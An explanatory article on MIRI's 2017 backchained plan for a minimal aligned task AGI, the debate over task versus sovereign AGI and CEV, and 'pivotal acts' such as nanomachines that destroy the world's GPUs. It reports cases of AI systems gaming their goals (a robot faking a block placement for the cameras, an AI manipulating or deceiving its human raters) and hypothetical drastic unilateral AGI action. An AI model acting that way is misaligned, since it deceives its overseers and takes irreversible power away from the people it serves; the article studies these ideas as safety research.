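# MIRI's 2017 plan for a minimal aligned AGI, and why it gave way to calls for a halt

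## What did MIRI say in 2017 about how humanity could survive AGI?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In December 2017 it published a short account of how humanity would most plausibly survive the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In that account, a careful developer, well ahead of its rivals, builds a deliberately limited AGI, makes sure it does what its builders intend, and uses it to prevent anyone else from building a deadly one. MIRI no longer expects this to happen. In 2020 it reported that the research it had begun in support of this scenario had largely failed, and since 2023 it has asked governments for an internationally enforced halt to progress toward AI smarter than humans.

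MIRI was founded in 2000 on the premise that creating "Friendly AI", meaning smarter-than-human AI with a good effect on the world, might be an unusually efficient way of doing good. It now claims to have been the first organisation to treat alignment as a technical problem, and concedes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

AGI here means AI that can reason and solve problems across most domains at least as well as people. Researchers disagree about the term. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists many disputes over what AGI is and whether "intelligence" and "generality" are sound concepts to base it on. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) describes general intelligence as roughly whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, even though evolution never selected them for either. A program that plays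 only Go lacks general intelligence, however well it plays.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when it is very capable. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has asked for much less than the perfect values the word sometimes suggests. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he described the basic challenge as using any strategy at all to get a significant chance that anyone survives, and he considered even that too difficult.

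### The change of mind about timing

Earlier in 2017, MIRI's senior staff had come to think that AGI might arrive sooner than they had supposed. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that the organisation's researchers on average gave "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two before. The researchers disagreed with one another, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by then. MIRI gave no percentages, so it is hard to tell how much their views had changed.

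The growth of the field was part of the evidence. AI research had become more exciting and better funded, which would draw in talent. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's lab FAIR all named AGI as their goal, and groups associated with AGI were showing signs of profit.

The rest was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which within a few months went from losing to the weakest human professionals to dominating the best. AlphaGo struck MIRI's staff because they did not regard it as a large conceptual advance. Fairly general methods and a great deal of computing power had met few obstacles on a task that looked hard, so MIRI inferred that perhaps fewer new ideas were needed to rival people elsewhere. That does not follow directly, because Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, and much of what an AGI would have to do has neither. In a footnote MIRI limited the observation to tasks that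 rely on pattern recognition as heavily as Go does, but it drew the wider conclusion in the main text.

With less time before AGI, fewer new organisations would enter the field, so existing groups would matter more. AGI would also be more likely to resemble the machine learning of the day. Both points matter for the December account, which depends on the right kind of developer being in the lead and on researchers having chosen a suitable design well in advance.

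### Eight steps, from the end to the beginning

MIRI (2017) gave its account under the heading "Strategic background", in the last part of a request for donations. MIRI starts from the outcome it wants and asks how that outcome is most likely to come about. It then asks the same question about each answer until it reaches something people can do today. MIRI calls this backchaining.

MIRI's answers are conditional on success. They don't imply that success is likely, just as a doctor can name the most likely reason a patient recovered from a usually fatal disease without thinking that recovery was likely.

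Step 1 is the good outcome, in which humanity works out the best long-run future it could have and brings it about, for the benefit of all sentient beings. MIRI thought people could say very little with confidence about what such a future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to fix one conception of it permanently would probably get both the goal and the execution wrong.

Humanity therefore needs what MIRI calls a stable period (step 2), during which people could gain the knowledge and abilities required to reach sound conclusions. In MIRI's examples, decision-makers might develop better judgement and reasoning, and researchers might solve the full alignment problem, which concerns AGI systems that act entirely on their own.

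Before that can happen, the acute risk period has to end (step 3). During this period, some actor could build an AGI that destroys humanity, and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI argued for dealing with this danger first because, if AGI carries a significant chance of existential catastrophe within a few decades, people have to respond under time pressure. Irreversible decisions about the long-run future made under that pressure would probably be catastrophically bad. MIRI did not defend the premise that AGI carries such a risk in this text, and someone who thinks early AGI will be safe by default has little reason to accept the steps further down the list.

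MIRI expected that actors would need a risk-mitigating technology to end the acute risk period (step 4). They could use it to carry out what MIRI elsewhere calls a pivotal act, an action that changes the strategic situation enough to end the danger. MIRI thought several future technologies might work but named none. It also didn't explain why governments could not end the period by agreement, without any new technology. MIRI's present call for a halt departs from the chain at this step.

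MIRI expected the technology to come from AGI itself (step 5), because it thought AGI would arrive before any other invention capable of ending the danger. In the scenario it considered most likely, a project would use task-directed AGI, built for limited jobs that its operators set, to automate a fairly small number of science and engineering tasks. MIRI thought the developer could be anything from a small startup to a multinational collaboration, depending on how much capital AGI required and how early in a research paradigm it came. All of this assumed that people could use early AGI systems safely.

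Step 6 is to build a minimal aligned AGI, meaning an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period, because MIRI thought every further capability would make alignment harder.

MIRI expected two conditions to explain such a success. Under condition 7a, an "operationally adequate" project, meaning one with the security, leadership, motives, caution and resources to build AGI safely, must be far enough ahead of its competitors to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any project of the time met all the criteria. Under condition 7b, the developers must have white-box understanding of their system late in development, meaning that they can say what each part is computing and why the whole is safe. Neither condition is enough without the other. A well-run project with an opaque system would have time to work on safety but no way to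 tell whether it had succeeded. If developers understood their system but had no lead, they might see that it was unsafe and hold it back, but a rival could then launch first.

The last step (step 8) is the earliest in time, and people could begin on it in 2017. Leading researchers would have to steer their work early toward designs that are comparatively easy to understand and align. MIRI expected that aligning most approaches to AGI after the fact would require multi-year delays, so developers could not count on adding understanding at the end.

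Some links between the steps are stronger than others, as MIRI's wording shows. Humanity "needs" a stable period, and the AGI-driven project "requires" a minimal aligned AGI. But MIRI claimed only that AGI was the most likely way to get the risk-mitigating technology soon enough. If the technology came from another source, the first four steps would still hold, but the other four would be unnecessary. A reader of a later MIRI post guessed at two other sources, enhanced human intelligence and whole brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer.

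### What the chain implies about the odds

The chain is conjunctive: success by this route requires every part of it to go right. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given that B has happened. The probability of the whole route is then

P(8) × P(7b | 8) × P(7a | 7b, 8) × P(6 | 7a, 7b, 8) × … × P(1 | all the others),

with nine factors, because step 7 has two parts. MIRI put no numbers on them, so the figures that follow are invented and only show how the arithmetic behaves. If each factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.39. At 0.7 each it falls to about 0.04. A single weak factor also caps the total: if the chance of an adequate project with a lead is one in ten, success by this route cannot exceed 10 per cent, however well everything else goes.

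The formula requires the probability of each step given the ones already achieved. A standard mistake is to use each step's probability on its own, which can differ a great deal because the steps are not independent. For example, a developer that puts most of its effort into alignment (part of 7a) is more likely to have picked a design that suits alignment (8). Such a design also shortens the safety work, so a smaller lead is enough.

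Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a coin toss decides whether the world handles AI competently. Each of the nine parts has a 95 per cent chance in the competent world and a 45 per cent chance in the other. The average for each part is 70 per cent, and multiplying those averages gives the same 4 per cent as before. The correct answer is about 32 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance of the competent world, where all nine parts succeed 63 per cent of the time. So the length of the list is weaker evidence for pessimism than it looks. If a common cause such as general competence affects most of the steps, the odds depend mainly on whether that cause is present.

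MIRI called its chain the "mainline" success scenario. In a footnote, it allowed for other paths to survival that it thought less probable but still likely enough to deserve some of the world's resources. The chance of a good outcome is the sum over all these paths. If the mainline had a 4 per cent chance and everything else together had 2, the mainline would make up two thirds of a 6 per cent total. If the chances were 40 and 20 per cent, its share would be the same, but the total would be 60 per cent. A reader can therefore accept MIRI's account of the most likely path and be either optimistic or pessimistic about humanity's prospects.

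Backchaining can miss the most likely complete route, because it picks the most likely cause at each stage. If 60 per cent of successes come about through cause A and 40 per cent through cause B, and A can arise in three equally likely ways but B in only one, someone working backwards would choose A and then one of the three ways it can arise. The resulting route would cover 20 per cent of successes, while the route through B would cover 40 per cent. MIRI said that it was ignoring many subtleties, and nothing in the post shows that it compared whole routes. Its chain is best read as one plausible route that a thoughtful group found by this method. The post does not give enough support for the claim that no other single route is more likely.

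### Whose plan it was

In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI reported that at least two people he had talked to read the eight steps as MIRI's organisational plan. He explained that the list describes what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well. MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. It was working on step 8 by reducing its own confusion about which designs lend themselves to alignment, so that AGI developers could later choose among designs more wisely.

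The fundraiser post supports him. MIRI wrote that it hoped to share insights and techniques with leading developers, with whom it was generally on good terms. Its finances also fit a research group that wanted to influence developers. Its spending for 2017 was about $1.9 million, and it aimed to hire around ten research staff over two years and reach a budget of $3.5 million in 2019.

When MIRI rewrote its bylaws in early 2013, its new purposes included implementing, "as necessary", a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser described that language as a compromise between himself and Yudkowsky, who was more confident that MIRI ought to try to build such an intelligence itself.

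The argument over how seriously MIRI meant its plan resumed in 2025. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai criticised what he called MIRI's plan of around 2013 to build a world-altering Friendly AI, which he had opposed since 2004. Several people with first-hand knowledge of MIRI replied, and their memories differed. One, who had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade, remembered a strategy of making technical progress, building a research field and improving the judgement of key decision-makers. Another recalled conversations at MIRI about what an aligned AGI might do to end the danger, and thought it unclear how large a role MIRI imagined for itself. Dai believed that a version of the plan with a more limited AI had lasted well beyond 2013, though he had not looked for evidence of how long.

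Most of this concerns the years before the fundraiser post. Bensinger's reading of the December 2017 text is better supported because it fits both the wording and the money. The recollections do not establish what individual staff privately hoped to do if their research succeeded. This is harder for outsiders to determine because MIRI kept part of its research confidential from 2017 onward.

### The explanation that came late

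MIRI admitted in its strategic section that a number of the points needed further explanation. It promised more detail "in the near future", including the criteria for an adequate project. In the spring, it had already announced write-ups on related subjects, including guidelines for AGI projects and an explanation of why alignment is hard.

A reader later wrote that he could find no further explanation of the strategy and asked whether one was still coming. Bensinger replied that MIRI had covered its own research plans in a November 2018 update, but that the staff had tried many times to explain their views on what AGI developers and the world need to do, and had failed to find wording they felt comfortable publishing. Some of the topics, he wrote, were "reasonably sensitive". He did not expect a large post on strategy within the next six months.

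*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), published on 30 May 2022, gives the fuller account of condition 7a and explains what MIRI had meant by an adequate project. According to the editor's note, Yudkowsky wrote the document in November 2017, four and a half years earlier, so a draft of the explanation existed before MIRI promised one in its fundraiser post.

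## Why build a limited AGI first?

MIRI's earlier goal was much more ambitious than the limited AGI it described in 2017. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." (*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, GreaterWrong).

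Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material, explains CEV with an example. Someone asks a friend for orange juice. The friend finds only lemonade in the refrigerator and brings that, because the person would have asked for it if they had seen inside. Under CEV, an AI would similarly act on what everyone would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could weigh all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, but only where their wishes largely agreed. The AI should prevent a machine from turning people into paperclips, since nearly everyone would presumably still object to that, but it should not interfere with pizza toppings, since people would still disagree about them.

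This indirect goal is meant to keep the mistakes of one generation, or one group of programmers, from becoming permanent. Ancient Greeks with a superintelligence might have told it to bring about glorious deaths in battle. If they had asked for their extrapolated volition instead, they would have left room for their moral views to improve. People with different values might also accept the procedure in advance, as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on how to measure it.

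### From sovereign to task AGI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own a "sovereign". An AI running CEV would be an example. He calls an AI that carries out orders a "genie", and MIRI calls this a task-directed AGI. The orders it receives are limited in scope, so a bounded amount of effort completes them and more effort after that achieves nothing.

Yudkowsky (2016) reported in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that MIRI and related organisations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task AGI. A reader of *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* later complained that MIRI had never explained why it stopped aiming directly for a sovereign and put a task AGI first. Arbital gives reasons for preferring a task AGI but does not record when or how MIRI's staff changed their minds.

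Some of the reasons are problems with CEV as a first project. A CEV system would pursue an open-ended mission without supervision, and even the terms of its goal, such as "know more", are hard to define. Developers might first need to build an AI that learns goals, then teach it to understand instructions as people mean them, and only then instruct it to carry out CEV. If the programmers check what CEV recommends before they let the AI act, they may be tempted to override it, as the ancient Greeks would have been if it had recommended a future without battles, but if they don't check, they may miss a fatal error.

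Arbital therefore recommends CEV for a project's second AI, so on this view MIRI had postponed CEV rather than abandoned it. CEV would make sense as a first target only if it turned out to be formally simpler than it seems and AGI were far enough away to allow a great deal of safety work first. If AGI were 20 years away or less, a task AGI would be the wiser choice.

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note that was more pessimistic. Bostrom had suggested that representatives of different views could bargain over decisions, with each having a random chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining failed. Thomas Cederborg noticed a flaw in this. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. Without a bargain, the other 99 per cent face an expected value of

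0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is worse than nothing at all. They would do better to let the 1 per cent have all the resources in exchange for not building the hell. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that anyone who could miss the point, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He thought it was probably a bad idea for people of ordinary human intelligence to try, even after long deliberation.

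A task AGI avoids some of the difficulties of a sovereign. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, the system can ask its users questions before and during a job if it notices an ambiguity. It needs only enough power for the job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Explaining to an AI what counts as curing cancer without killing the patients is difficult, but it may be simpler than explaining everything that people value. Even so, Arbital says the change might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

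With a limited AGI, the people who give the orders keep their power, and the temptation to abuse it, for as long as the system runs. With a sovereign, the temptation is mostly confined to the development phase. Mitchell Porter, a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions*, objected in 2022 that the plan was for one organisation to take over the world with its AGI and work out afterwards what to do with it. He preferred to complete the theory of CEV before anyone built AGI and spread it widely, so that whoever got there first would know what to do. Bensinger replied that a fully aligned AGI would probably take decades of experience with working AGI systems, since the early ones would have bugs, and that a rushed job could lock in the wrong future. If Bensinger is right about the decades, Porter's alternative is not available. The operators would still need to be trustworthy, which MIRI's chain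 leaves to the criteria for an adequate project.

### Ways to limit a system

In his 2016 list of open problems, Yudkowsky described a safe task AGI as one that, if asked to paint all the cars on Earth pink, would do only that. It would not paint everything pink to be sure of covering every car, or use white paint and pink lighting because white paint is cheaper. It also would not build self-replicating machines that kept going after they had painted the last car.

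The developers first have to specify the task. If they hold up a picture of a pink car in front of a webcam, the AI receives only pixels, and "more pink pixels" fits that evidence as well as "more pink cars". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano added a real case he had heard from Chelsea Finn, who works on robot learning. A robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot placed it so that it only looked to the cameras as if it was in the slot. Christiano recalled that the researchers solved this by giving the system its joint positions, and he said that the case did not show the full difficulty. In Yudkowsky's version of the problem, one user holds up objects and another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The AI might learn to find strawberries, or it might learn to get the button pressed, and then study the second user for ways to make that happen. One possible remedy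 is to force the learned goal to be about a direct relation between object and button that does not run through the user. Another is for the AI to notice when several simple concepts fit its training examples and ask which one the user intended.

Conservative concepts reduce the damage when the examples are incomplete. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits, but so does "odd numbers between 3 and 19", which is nearly as simple and includes far fewer new cases. An AI that had learned "burrito" this narrowly would make something very similar to the burritos it had seen, so nobody would have to think of showing it a poisoned one labelled as wrong. Christiano doubted that this needed separate work. He wanted to turn almost all of these problems into ordinary learning problems first, then see which parts were hard.

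Limiting an AI's impact is a way to avoid having to define harm. An AI told to fill a cauldron might use a self-replicating robot that then floods the neighbourhood. The developers could try to teach it every kind of bad effect, or they could have it avoid all large effects, or check them with the user, in the hope that "large" is much simpler to define than "bad". Yudkowsky pointed out that such an AI might freeze everything in place to minimise change, edit people's brains so that they didn't notice what it had done, or cancel out the benefits that the users wanted.

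Those failures come from pushing a measure to its extreme, so Yudkowsky also wanted mild optimisation. A mild optimiser paints the car, keeps side effects reasonably small and then stops, without searching for the plan with the least possible impact. Having the AI accept any plan that scores above some threshold isn't enough, because rebuilding itself as an all-out optimiser might also score above it.

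Safe shutdown takes more than switching off the computer. If the AI has started building nanomachines, the stop button has to stop those too. Yudkowsky suggested calling a plan "abortable" if the AI could, at any moment, quickly convert it into one with low impact. This definition requires a sound measure of impact, so failing to develop one would also undermine this approach to safe shutdown.

Developers could also limit what the system can do or think about. Arbital's *Limited AGI* recommends that the AI never run a dangerous search, which is safer than running one and hoping for a harmless answer. A "behaviorist" AI, for example, might understand materials well enough to invent nanotechnology but not model human minds in detail, which would make it harder for the AI to manipulate people. But a general intelligence does not have one module for thinking about cars and another for planes,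 so its builders can't simply adjust its ability in each area separately. More knowledge and resources also help with almost any goal, so the limits have to hold even when exceeding them would be useful to the system.

As of 2016, all of these were research topics that described what a limited AGI would require without showing that anyone could build one. Yudkowsky listed the known ways most of them could fail.

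### Two identical strawberries

Another of Yudkowsky's examples, which he and Bensinger used as a benchmark, is placing two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular but not the molecular level. The AI should do this without wrecking anything, and then stop.

Nobody knows how to make such a pair, so passing the test would take engineering ability well beyond ours, which an AI too weak to be dangerous would not have. The goal involves almost no ethics, and biologists could check the result under a microscope. If developers could not get a powerful AI to do even this safely, the reason would probably be that they could not direct it at all, rather than that human values are obscure. Stopping is part of the test because a system whose only goal was to produce the strawberries could always do more, such as acquiring more equipment to make certain that the cells matched.

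Bensinger thought the task was similar in difficulty and kind to what an AGI would have to do to stop other AGIs from killing everyone. If people knew how to align an AI to do it, he expected humanity to have a double-digit percentage chance of surviving and flourishing. Yudkowsky required less safety than the example may suggest. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

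The strawberry task is an imperfect stand-in for the real job, because an act that protects the whole world may need to affect far more than a plate of strawberries. Bensinger also conceded that this kind of alignment would be more brittle than CEV, because it depends on the operators choosing exactly the right tasks and procedures.

### Minimal does not mean minimally aligned

If a limited AGI is safer than an unlimited one, the first AGI built should be as limited as its job allows. GreaterWrong's *Minimality principle*, which Yudkowsky last edited in October 2017, says that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops later AGIs from destroying the world six months afterwards. The danger to minimise is in the thinking the plan requires of the AI, so the plan with the mildest-looking physical steps may not be the safest. For example, an AI that could talk world leaders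 into an agreement would need a detailed understanding of how to influence people, while building a strange new machine might require safer thinking.

The argument for stopping at the minimum is that every further capability must also be aligned, and that could fail. The chances of success multiply, as they do along MIRI's chain. If, for illustration, developers had a 95 per cent chance of aligning each capability, independently of the others, they would align all of 10 about 60 per cent of the time, but all of 30 only about 21 per cent. If one method aligned every capability at once, the other 20 would add little risk.

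A commenter on *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* doubted that intelligence comes in pieces. He suggested that there is no minimal arithmetician, because someone who understands arithmetic can build a perfect calculator and someone who doesn't will build a hopeless one. If general intelligence has a simple core like that, developers may have no way to build only as much of it as they need. The lack of separate modules, which Arbital acknowledged, makes this a serious difficulty. Developers could still limit how much computing the system does or which jobs they give it, but those safeguards are weaker than leaving a capability out.

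An AGI can also be too limited. *AGI Ruin* argues that people cannot retreat to weak AI and safe problems, because the next developer would still be free to build something lethal.

At least two people misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI", or thought MIRI was recommending weak systems as a substitute for thorough safety work. MIRI added a correction to its post. Bensinger wrote that developers should make alignment their top priority and over-engineer for safety, and "also" keep capabilities to the bare minimum. "Minimal" most naturally describes how capable the system is, and "task-directed" describes how it gets its goals. One reader wondered whether minimal aligned AGI was an extra stage before task-directed AGI, but it isn't.

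Keeping an AGI weak is no substitute for aligning it, because developers may misjudge how capable it is. Bensinger wrote that a good plan should work, or at least fail safely, if the AI turns out much smarter than its builders intended. A reader then asked whether developers who knew of one unsolved problem, and expected it to appear only above a certain level of intelligence, could run the system well below that level. Bensinger answered that a project that had to rely heavily on this with its first AGI was probably in a really bad state. He wanted a system that would not look for solutions its operators didn't want, rather than one that looked for them and failed for lack of hardware. The second kind becomes dangerous as soon as someone gives it more computing power, or it learns to use what it has more efficiently.

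### Is the limited task really easier?

In an exchange with Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky gave a probability of over 50 per cent that a sovereign would be far harder to build than a task AGI. But he allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting a powerful AI to do anything its developers specify, in which case a task AGI would be only slightly easier to build.

Christiano thought the restriction would add little safety and be a serious handicap, because a system that had to consult people on every longer-term decision would soon fall hopelessly behind one that didn't. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine a genie that is safe when it consults people, then a version that usually predicts their answers and consults them only occasionally. The second version should fail catastrophically only if the first would have failed anyway or if a prediction is wrong, and he expected most wrong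 predictions to produce ordinary mistakes. A system would not need a complete theory of human values to predict that its user would never order his own death.

Yudkowsky largely accepted this step but doubted that any AI people ought to build could make the most important predictions. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and the AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI reasonably guesses "red" for the tenth, but that barrel contains white balls, so the guess is badly wrong. Asking a person is worth the delay in new situations like this, where human judgement departs from the earlier pattern. The example gives a reason to keep people involved, but Christiano's worry about the burden of consulting them depends on how often such cases arise, which the example doesn't show.

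Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection in 2022, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions*. She thought CEV might be the easier target. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent prefers it, and Kosoy expected "the utility function of a given agent" to be a natural concept with a fairly short mathematical description. The seemingly simpler goal "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" also depends on human values, because any action uses up materials and gives off heat, and only those values determine which effects are undesirable.

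Yudkowsky replied that if humans had a utility function and developers knew what it was, nobody would need CEV. But developers would have to infer it from data gathered while their AI was still weak and its options familiar, then rely on the answer when the AI was dangerously intelligent and its options were new. No sensor detects what people really want, and an AI could deceive the human raters or take them apart. He considered this much harder than training an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from its operators. Arbital's discussion of CEV supports his doubt that humans have a utility function. Experiments in behavioural economics have found people with circular preferences, which no utility function can produce. An example would be someone who picks onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions.

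Kosoy had a partial answer to the point about deceiving raters. In her PreDCA proposal, the AI infers which programs the universe was running before anyone switched the AI on, picks out those that behave like agents, and works out what they were trying to achieve. Taking people apart afterwards would not change what those goals had been, because their programs had already run. She admitted that it is not trivial to define when the universe is "running" a program, or which programs count as agents, though she believed her theory could do so at least approximately.

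Kosoy was right that a short instruction in English can be very hard to specify. But a short definition of "utility function" does not by itself provide a way to find a particular person's utility function, and her proposal for finding it was untested.

Bensinger granted that a limited task might even be harder than CEV, but argued for it because of time pressure. Developers would have to get CEV working within a few months or years of learning how to build AGI, before someone else destroyed the world, and he did not think that was possible. A limited task was a gamble that might work in that time. Kosoy answered that researchers could do most of the work in advance, by studying simplified settings or assuming algorithms with certain properties, and carry the results over once real AGI arrived. She acknowledged that this would be difficult with deep learning, because people did not understand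 its inner workings well enough to know where such results would apply. The argument from time pressure therefore depends on the assumption that alignment theory will be unfinished when AGI arrives.

Bensinger also thought a nearly correct CEV would be worse than a nearly correct task AGI. He feared an s-risk, an outcome with suffering on an enormous scale, and said even a tiny chance of one was alarming. Kosoy could imagine an AI that realised people don't want to die and kept them alive for ever in total sensory deprivation, but she thought such cases unlikely. An AI that only makes strawberries and never models people has no comparable reason to keep anyone alive and suffering. John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, pointed out that "95 per cent correct" is ambiguous. An estimate of human values that is off by 5 per cent everywhere would get within 5 per cent of the best possible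 future, but one that is wildly wrong in 5 per cent of situations could be disastrous. Bensinger's comparison holds only if the error is of the second kind, and neither he nor Kosoy had a way to estimate how likely that was.

Wentworth agreed with Kosoy on the main question. He argued that developers can't define limited impact without a lot of information about which changes people care about, whereas an AI that knew human values would already be as corrigible as people want it to be. Bensinger suggested restricting what the AI thinks about instead, for example to a particular five cubic feet of space, though he knew of no research that would make this possible. Wentworth answered that a machine building nanotechnology in a small cube and ignoring everything outside might release as much heat as a nuclear weapon. Bensinger replied that he meant a system only slightly smarter than people,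 perhaps in Antarctica or on the Moon, with humans watching for waste. He argued that people would have a fair chance of noticing its side effects because it would not be trying to hide them.

Under that reply, the people who monitor the system still have to apply human values. They can protect only against harm that is slow and local enough for them to see. The case for building a limited AGI first therefore depends on whether some task is small enough to supervise this way and still large enough to end the danger.

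## What would the AGI do to end the danger?

In the 2017 account, a project ends the danger by having a limited AGI carry out a few science and engineering tasks. MIRI did not say what those tasks were, but its strategy update earlier that year had referred readers to a survey of the options by Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, considered a world in which AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for people to react. If every AI project then carries some risk of killing everyone, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. With a risk r per project, the chance of surviving n projects is

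(1 − r)^n.

Suppose r is 1 per cent. Humanity then has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 projects, and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500. If better safety work cuts r to 0.1 per cent, the chance of surviving 500 projects rises to 61 per cent, but the chance of surviving 5,000 is still below 1 per cent. Safer projects delay a catastrophe but don't prevent it if people keep starting new ones and the risk of each stops falling.

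Dewey found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk. Governments could coordinate internationally. Someone could build a sovereign AI, which would protect the world on its own initiative. An "AI-empowered project" could keep people in charge and use AI to gain the abilities it needs. Or some technology other than AI could give its owners a decisive advantage. Any of these strategies has to work even if governments nationalise, regulate or restrict AI projects, and despite the many developers who can't or won't do the work of keeping their systems under control.

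MIRI borrowed Dewey's phrase "AI-empowered project" for its December 2017 account, and the plan described there is one. Yudkowsky's 2004 CEV proposal was for a sovereign AI, and MIRI's current call for a halt is a form of international coordination, so MIRI has favoured three of Dewey's four strategies over two decades.

The preference for AGI was never as strong as the 2017 list suggests. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, a question-and-answer session from his second week as MIRI's executive director, Soares (2015) mostly agreed with Dewey's paper. He saw few paths to victory, and all of them required either an aligned AGI strong enough to stop misaligned systems from rapidly improving themselves or a very large amount of global coordination. Both looked hard to him, but AGI looked "slightly more promising". When someone asked which work on existential risk was most neglected, he named policy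 and international coordination.

Soares also doubted the most discussed alternative technology, whole brain emulation. He expected researchers to learn enough about intelligence from rough scans and partial simulations to build an AI before they had a working copy of a human brain.

A year before his paper came out, Dewey listed safety engineering, regulation and "radical solutions" such as extreme surveillance in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014). He judged that working out a complete solution in advance was probably too hard. He preferred to make future people better informed about the risk, better coordinated and better equipped with safety knowledge, which is much the same advice MIRI's critics later gave.

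### What makes an act pivotal

MIRI's staff call the decisive step a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers use the term for an action that secures a good outcome or makes one far more likely. Before late 2021, "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, so older texts may call the destruction of the world a pivotal event.

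The definition is deliberately narrow. Suppose a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher may be tempted to write about unemployed truck drivers because they know they can finish that paper. They could argue that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries more hostile, which makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each link might hold, but unemployment is one of a great many influences on relations between countries, and the same kind of argument would make almost any research relevant. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market all fail to meet Arbital's standard.

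Arbital explains the standard with a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary AI systems, and the aces are superintelligences, red if they turn out well and black if they kill everyone. People keep dealing until an ace appears or some other card stops the game. If each card has a probability a of being a red ace and b of being a black one, the chance that the first ace is red is

a / (a + b),

and the ordinary cards drop out of the calculation. Adding more of them, or dealing 1 per cent slower, makes no difference to who wins. A card that changed the aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would be pivotal, and so would one that permanently stopped the deal before a black ace came up, if the world it left behind was a good one.

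The calculation assumes that the mix of aces stays fixed. If researchers learn more about alignment over time, later aces are more likely to be red. A long enough delay then becomes valuable in itself, which is part of the case for a halt.

Arbital's potential pivotal acts include enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than anyone alive today. A limited AGI might also upload human minds by scanning brains and running them as software. It might prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage, or build nanotechnology that leads directly to one of these results. Arbital lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, although it is the item closest to what MIRI now wants.

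A pivotal act does not have to stop other AGI projects by itself. In Arbital's uploading example, an AGI that cannot model human minds in detail builds a device that runs fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, so a century of their work would take less than four days. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would work much faster than the rest of the world. If they succeeded, somebody would still have to use their solution to end the acute risk period before a careless project finished its own AGI.

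This idea lasted longer than the plan to carry it out with an AGI. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) quoted a footnote according to which Soares and Yudkowsky both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example through uploading, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter humans.

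### Burning the chips

Yudkowsky's best-known example is to have an AGI build nanomachines that destroy the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run most large AI systems. *Pivotal act*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, traces the example to Yudkowsky's published conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021, though people usually cite *AGI Ruin* for it.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky used nanomachines that destroy the world's GPUs as a slight overestimate of how powerful an AGI would have to be to keep others from destroying the world over the next few months or years. He did not propose building them, and he thought that nanomachines hunting for chips across the whole world would be needlessly hard to align. He expected every real candidate to be too politically unacceptable to name in public, so he used a placeholder to discuss the scale of the problem without defending a plan.

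Destroying the chips once would not be enough. In a 2022 discussion, one sceptic predicted that every government would treat the responsible team as an enemy, and that countries would rebuild the factories in a more hostile world. John Wentworth, who defended pivotal acts in that exchange, agreed that melting the chips would count as one only if something also prevented new chips from being made. He suggested, without much conviction, nanomachines that would be extremely hard to eradicate and would do little except destroy GPUs. The sceptic answered that engineers would find chips that the nanomachines didn't recognise.

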